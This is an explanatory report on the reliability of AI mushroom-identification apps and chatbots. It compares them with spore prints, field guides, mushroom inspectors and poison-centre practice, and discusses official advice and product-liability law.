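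Adding models soon stops helping if they tend to err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. The average of *n* such estimates is about as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation. For 30 models, this comes to 1.65.

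Models' errors can be correlated for reasons other than a shared fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. The gap may overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong at once and the human figures come from a different study.

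### When the photograph is the cause

Two networks may also misclassify the same picture because it lacks the necessary evidence. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 networks of five designs on the same collection of skin photographs. The number of images that every network got wrong was far higher than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had got right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis was 0.61 for the easy images and 0.08 for the difficult ones.

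The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the easy images were easier than average and some of the difficult ones may have been mislabeled. But it suggests that an expert who sees only the app's photograph can fail for the same reason as the app. Picture Mushroom has offered paid expert verification, according to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*. An expert who receives the same picture of the cap still can't see the sac at the base of the stem, so an expert who asks for a picture of the base is much more useful.

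A person looking at the same photograph is a partly separate check, because people interpret pictures differently from networks. *LAION-C* (2025) compares people and vision models on distorted images, using a scale on which 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 means that they fail on the same pictures. The results ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Sending the picture to the same model again is a poor way to get a second opinion. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models on following coloured paths through an image. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases, although a great many sequences were possible.

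The one comparison on mushrooms tested networks joined into a single system, which is different from asking two apps and comparing their answers. Sevindik, Korkmaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN Architectures, Fusion Strategies, and Explainable AI*, classified photographs of seven kinds of ink cap. Their best single network was right 89.35% of the time, and a system combining its internal features with another network's was right 88.89% of the time, a difference of about one test photograph. The study does show one way apps can come to share errors, since about 95% of the photographs came from public biodiversity collections that other developers can also use.

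A spore print adds more than another app would because it fails for different reasons than apps do. Two species with similar caps can mislead every app, but their spores may still differ in colour. Microscopic examination, which Tam and colleagues say fungus identification often requires, also uses features that an ordinary photograph doesn't record.

Tasting a small piece and waiting for symptoms can't rule out amatoxins, and it is even less useful for ruling out deadly webcaps. *Toxic tales from daily life at the Tox*, from the Swiss poison centre Tox Info Suisse, gives a delay of two to 17 days before webcaps cause kidney failure.

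### Field guides that nobody may have checked

A good field guide can correct an app because its author knows which look-alikes matter and how to tell them apart. But a reader who only compares pictures will find that the wrong species matches too. The text about gills, spores and the base of the stem provides a separate check, which is only as reliable as the author's knowledge.

In 2023 the New York Mycological Society warned foragers about a flood of mushroom books on Amazon that seemed to be machine-written. Public Citizen describes one publisher that released guides for every US state, as many as 30 in a day, with no named author. Amazon then limited each author or publisher to three new books a day, which slows mass production but involves no check on accuracy.

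Detection programs rated samples from some of the suspicious books as almost certainly AI-generated, but these programs are unreliable, and nobody has established that a machine wrote the guides. Claypool, who wrote the Public Citizen report, bought the Rhode Island guide and found that most of its text matched a website that appeared to promote mushroom supplements. The guide also copied Wikipedia, a photograph from MykoWeb and several pages of a mycologist's presentation. A reader couldn't count it as a separate source, whoever or whatever compiled it. If a chatbot and a guide both repeat one website's error, the forager will take their agreement as confirmation.

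AI-generated pictures can also mislead. Claypool found a Twitter account that labelled an AI-generated image as the edible porcini, although the mushroom in it looked more like a toxic *Amanita*. A search engine may return such an image to someone checking an app's answer, and a developer may collect it as training data.

### Using an app only to stop

Because the two kinds of mistake have such different consequences, a forager can discard a mushroom classified as "poisonous" but treat an "edible" result as only a name to investigate.

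The imaginary app from earlier labeled 12% of deadly mushrooms edible and 10% of edible ones poisonous. Of 10,000 finds in the safer place, 200 are deadly. The app labels 176 of these poisonous, along with 980 edible ones. Discarding everything labeled poisonous wastes 980 meals, worth about $20,000 at $20 each, which is far less than the expected loss from eating one more death cap.

If dark spore prints come from 99% of edible mushrooms and 0.1% of deadly ones, as assumed before, a mushroom that the app called poisonous still has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of being deadly after a dark print. This is well above the threshold of 1 in 75,000, so the forager should discard it.

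The app leaves 8,844 finds with an "edible" verdict, and 24 of them are deadly. For every "edible" verdict, the forager needs to look up the named species' dangerous look-alikes and check the mushroom for features that rule out each one. This step is easy to skip, as Claypool did in 2019 when he identified honey mushrooms with books, websites and an app called Seek, and ate some. He started reading about look-alikes only after his stomach felt odd, and then learned of the deadly funeral bell. He called an ambulance, but his sources had apparently been right, and he had probably had a panic attack and mild indigestion.

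### After someone has eaten the mushroom

The rule doesn't work for a poison centre, because the caller has already eaten the mushroom. The centre has to decide whether the caller can safely stay at home, which means excluding every dangerous species they might have eaten. An app that misses 12% of deadly mushrooms can't do that. Its warnings wouldn't help much either, since 980 of the 1,156 "poisonous" verdicts in the example were false alarms. That proportion would change because callers eat a different mix of mushrooms, but each false alarm could now mean a night in hospital instead of a lost meal.

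Mycologists can help, but O'Malley and O'Malley (2026) say in the MSD Manual's *Mushroom Poisoning* that an experienced one is seldom available immediately, so doctors usually base treatment on symptoms. BfR asks people to keep kitchen scraps, leftovers and vomit because specialists can examine them for spores.

Doctors can also test a patient's urine for amatoxins, a check that doesn't depend on the mushroom's appearance. Dimitrova and colleagues cite a Slovak study of 698 patients with suspected death cap poisoning, in which the urine test produced no false negatives between 6 and 47 hours after the meal. The blood test had no diagnostic value. A negative urine test would not rule out webcap poisoning, because webcaps contain a different poison.

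Advising people to call an expert whenever they are in doubt can overload the experts. Tahiti Infos' *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes French poison centres overwhelmed by worried people calling on the advice of AI answers, often about something as minor as an out-of-date yoghurt. Calls in July and August rose by 22% in Toulouse and 78% in Marseille. The head of the Marseille centre fears that doctors treating a patient in a coma will have to wait on the same telephone line.

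### What inspectors do

Switzerland has official mushroom inspection bodies, whose association, VAPKO, celebrated its hundredth anniversary in October 2025 (VAPKO, 2025). Foragers bring their harvest to a local inspector, who sorts it, confiscates what is unsafe and issues a slip for the rest. In some villages, such as Gemeinde Füllinsdorf, near Basel, foragers reach the inspector by telephone.

Gass's *Pilzkontrollen 2024 durch das Kantonale Laboratorium Basel-Stadt* gives three years of results for the city of Basel. The percentages below assume one slip per inspection.

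| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection slips | 788 | 175 | 508 |
| Inspections with poisonous mushrooms | 31 (3.9%) | 40 (22.9%) | 58 (11.4%) |
| Inspections with deadly mushrooms | 12 (1.5%) | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |

In one case, the inspectors removed death caps from a family's harvest. Schiess also reports in *Pilzkontrollen 2025 durch das Kantonale Laboratorium Basel-Stadt* that inspectors found deadly species in two inspections in 2025 and inedible or poisonous ones in more than 200.

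Over the three years in the table, about 1% of inspections found a deadly mushroom. These inspections are some of the best available evidence on what foragers carry home, but people who choose to have their mushrooms checked may be more cautious than other foragers, or less sure of what they picked. The share of inspections that found poisonous mushrooms varied almost sixfold from year to year, so a base rate from one season may be badly wrong for the next.

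Inspection results reported by weight can hide the danger. Brülhart (2026) reports in *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* that foragers brought 112.6 kilograms of mushrooms to inspections for two communities in the canton of Fribourg and took 109.3 kilograms home. The deadly mushrooms brought in, all funeral bells, weighed 16 grams.

Many of the people who do this work in Germany are volunteers. LAGuS, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's state health office, reports that advisers there removed 150 highly poisonous mushrooms, including 41 death caps and 45 funeral bells, during about 2,200 consultations. One basket can contain several death caps, so at most 1.9% of the consultations involved one. At their spring and autumn meetings, the advisers have also practised recognising species from kitchen scraps, as they would have to after a poisoning. BfR describes German advisers' knowledge as certified and refers people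 to the German Mycological Society's list of experts.

French foragers can ask a pharmacist to check their mushrooms. Vidal's *Les champignons comme bioaccumulateurs des polluants telluriques* gives pharmacists a central role in preventing poisonings, but figures are hard to find on how many baskets they check or how often they are wrong.

Error rates are also missing for Swiss and German inspectors, because their reports count only the poisonous mushrooms they caught. If 1% of baskets contain a deadly mushroom, an inspector can miss at most about one in 765 of those baskets and still meet the threshold of 1 in 75,000. To show this by testing alone, an inspector would have to check about 2,300 deadly baskets without a miss. Basel's inspectors found five a year on average, so reaching that number would take them more than four centuries.

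The main reason to trust inspectors is therefore how they work. An inspector handles the whole mushroom and checks the entire basket, whereas an app user may photograph one mushroom and assume that the others belong to the same species. Inspectors also see what other local people are finding, which gives them a local base rate that an app user usually lacks. Schiess, for example, notes that some boletes were scarcer than usual in 2025 and that the horn of plenty dominated the autumn baskets.

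Inspectors are also accountable in a way that most apps are not. The slip shows the forager which office made the decision, and an inspector who makes a mistake can learn of it because, according to VAPKO, its experts also identify mushrooms for the Swiss poison centre, doctors and hospitals. However, VAPKO considers a national legal framework urgent if the inspections are to continue, and has launched a petition for one.

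### Official advice

Authorities differ on how far to accept apps. BfR says apps are good for general information about a species but often fail to identify a mushroom reliably, so people should use them only with great caution. ANSES, the French food safety agency, goes further and advises people not to eat mushrooms they have identified with an app, according to SeniorActu's *Champignons identifiés par l'IA*. Victoria's health department tells people to buy mushrooms from shops and says no home test can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, as *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports.

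French and Swiss authorities also differ on when foragers should ask an expert. ANSES tells foragers to have their harvest checked at the slightest doubt, according to SeniorActu's *Intoxications aux champignons*. BLV's *Pilze sammeln*, a leaflet from the Swiss federal food safety office, tells them to always have it checked. The Swiss rule is safer for app users because a confident wrong answer removes the doubt that would have sent a French forager to a specialist. But the Swiss rule also takes far more of inspectors' time, and few countries have enough inspectors.

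French officials have blamed apps for some poisonings since at least 2021. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said that recognition apps led to some of the mix-ups among the more than 1,300 poisonings in the second half of 2020, but it didn't say how many.

A more recent figure from south-western France is weaker evidence. Nouvelle-Aquitaine recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in October 2026, up from 74 in October 2025, and the head of the Bordeaux poison centre links the rise to AI. However, France's poisonings peaked in September in 2025 instead of the usual October, so October 2025 may have been unusually quiet. Some poisonings also have nothing to do with misidentification. Among the French meals in 2025 for which poison centres could establish the cooking time, 10% included raw mushrooms.

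### Disclaimers, marketing and liability

Some tools prompt users to ask whether a mushroom is edible but don't answer the question. In early 2024, Claypool examined mushroom chatbots that outside developers had built on ChatGPT and offered in OpenAI's GPT Store. Four of them displayed sample questions about edibility, such as "is this mushroom safe to eat?" When he sent photographs, they mostly declined to name a species and recommended an expert. He thought one of these disclaimers was nearly perfect.

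Another chatbot that declined to identify his first picture made two serious errors about the second, which showed a funeral bell. It said the mushroom had no ring and that its gills were free from the stem, although the picture showed a faint ring and attached gills. A beginner could have used that description to rule out the right species. The chatbot never called the mushroom edible, so a check for forbidden words such as "safe" would not have caught the errors.

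Public Citizen wants companies to state when they use AI and to remind users every time, not just once in the terms of use, that it makes mistakes. It also wants them to test high-risk uses before release and publish the error rates. It says an app should never attach an edibility rating to a name that AI has supplied. This would remove the most explicit false assurance, though users could still look up whether the named species is edible.

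Without tests, developers can advertise almost anything about their apps. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, a review of apps about snakebite, found one advertised as more than 100% accurate. The reviewers tried another app on 24 photographs of snakes. It identified two correctly and wrongly labelled ten as non-venomous, the equivalent of calling a poisonous mushroom edible.

A poisoned user's chance of winning damages depends partly on whether the law treats an app as a product or as information. In the US case Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and they sued its American publisher. A federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that strict product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court also suggested that software might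 count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A poisoned forager could therefore argue that an app is a product, like a faulty compass, though its maker could compare it to the book.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly counts software as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use, and according to the preamble, a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. The injured person must still show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although a court may presume either in some technically complex cases. A saved photograph, the app's answer and leftovers from the meal would be useful evidence.

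Public Citizen demands similar protection in the United States, including a ban on contract terms that force injured users into private arbitration. Liability could also make apps more cautious than is useful. Thomas Lefèvre, a French doctor and AI researcher whom AFP interviewed, expects AI companies to keep directing people to poison centres to avoid being held responsible. That would add to the centres' workload.

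### The case for the apps

Even Public Citizen thinks identification apps are reliable enough to be powerful educational tools for people who don't plan to eat what they find. Someone who photographs every mushroom on a walk learns names, which helps them use field guides and get involved in local clubs. Claypool used Seek as a beginner and later uploaded his finds to iNaturalist, where other users check them.

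Apps can also narrow the search. A beginner with a brown mushroom will find it easier to check five suggested names than to search a guide to 1,000 species. The right species may not be among the five, so the forager still has to be willing to reject them all. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) argues that automatic identification could also support citizen science and large records of biodiversity. But *Automatic Fungi Recognition* reports that none of the popular apps it examined in 2021 passed its data to mycologists or to the main international database.

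Defenders can also argue that apps prevent some poisonings. This must happen at least occasionally, but how often is unknown. Inspection offices could help measure it by asking visitors, before examining the basket, what an app had told them. The answers would show how often an app had called a deadly mushroom edible, and how often it had correctly warned someone who still hoped to eat it.
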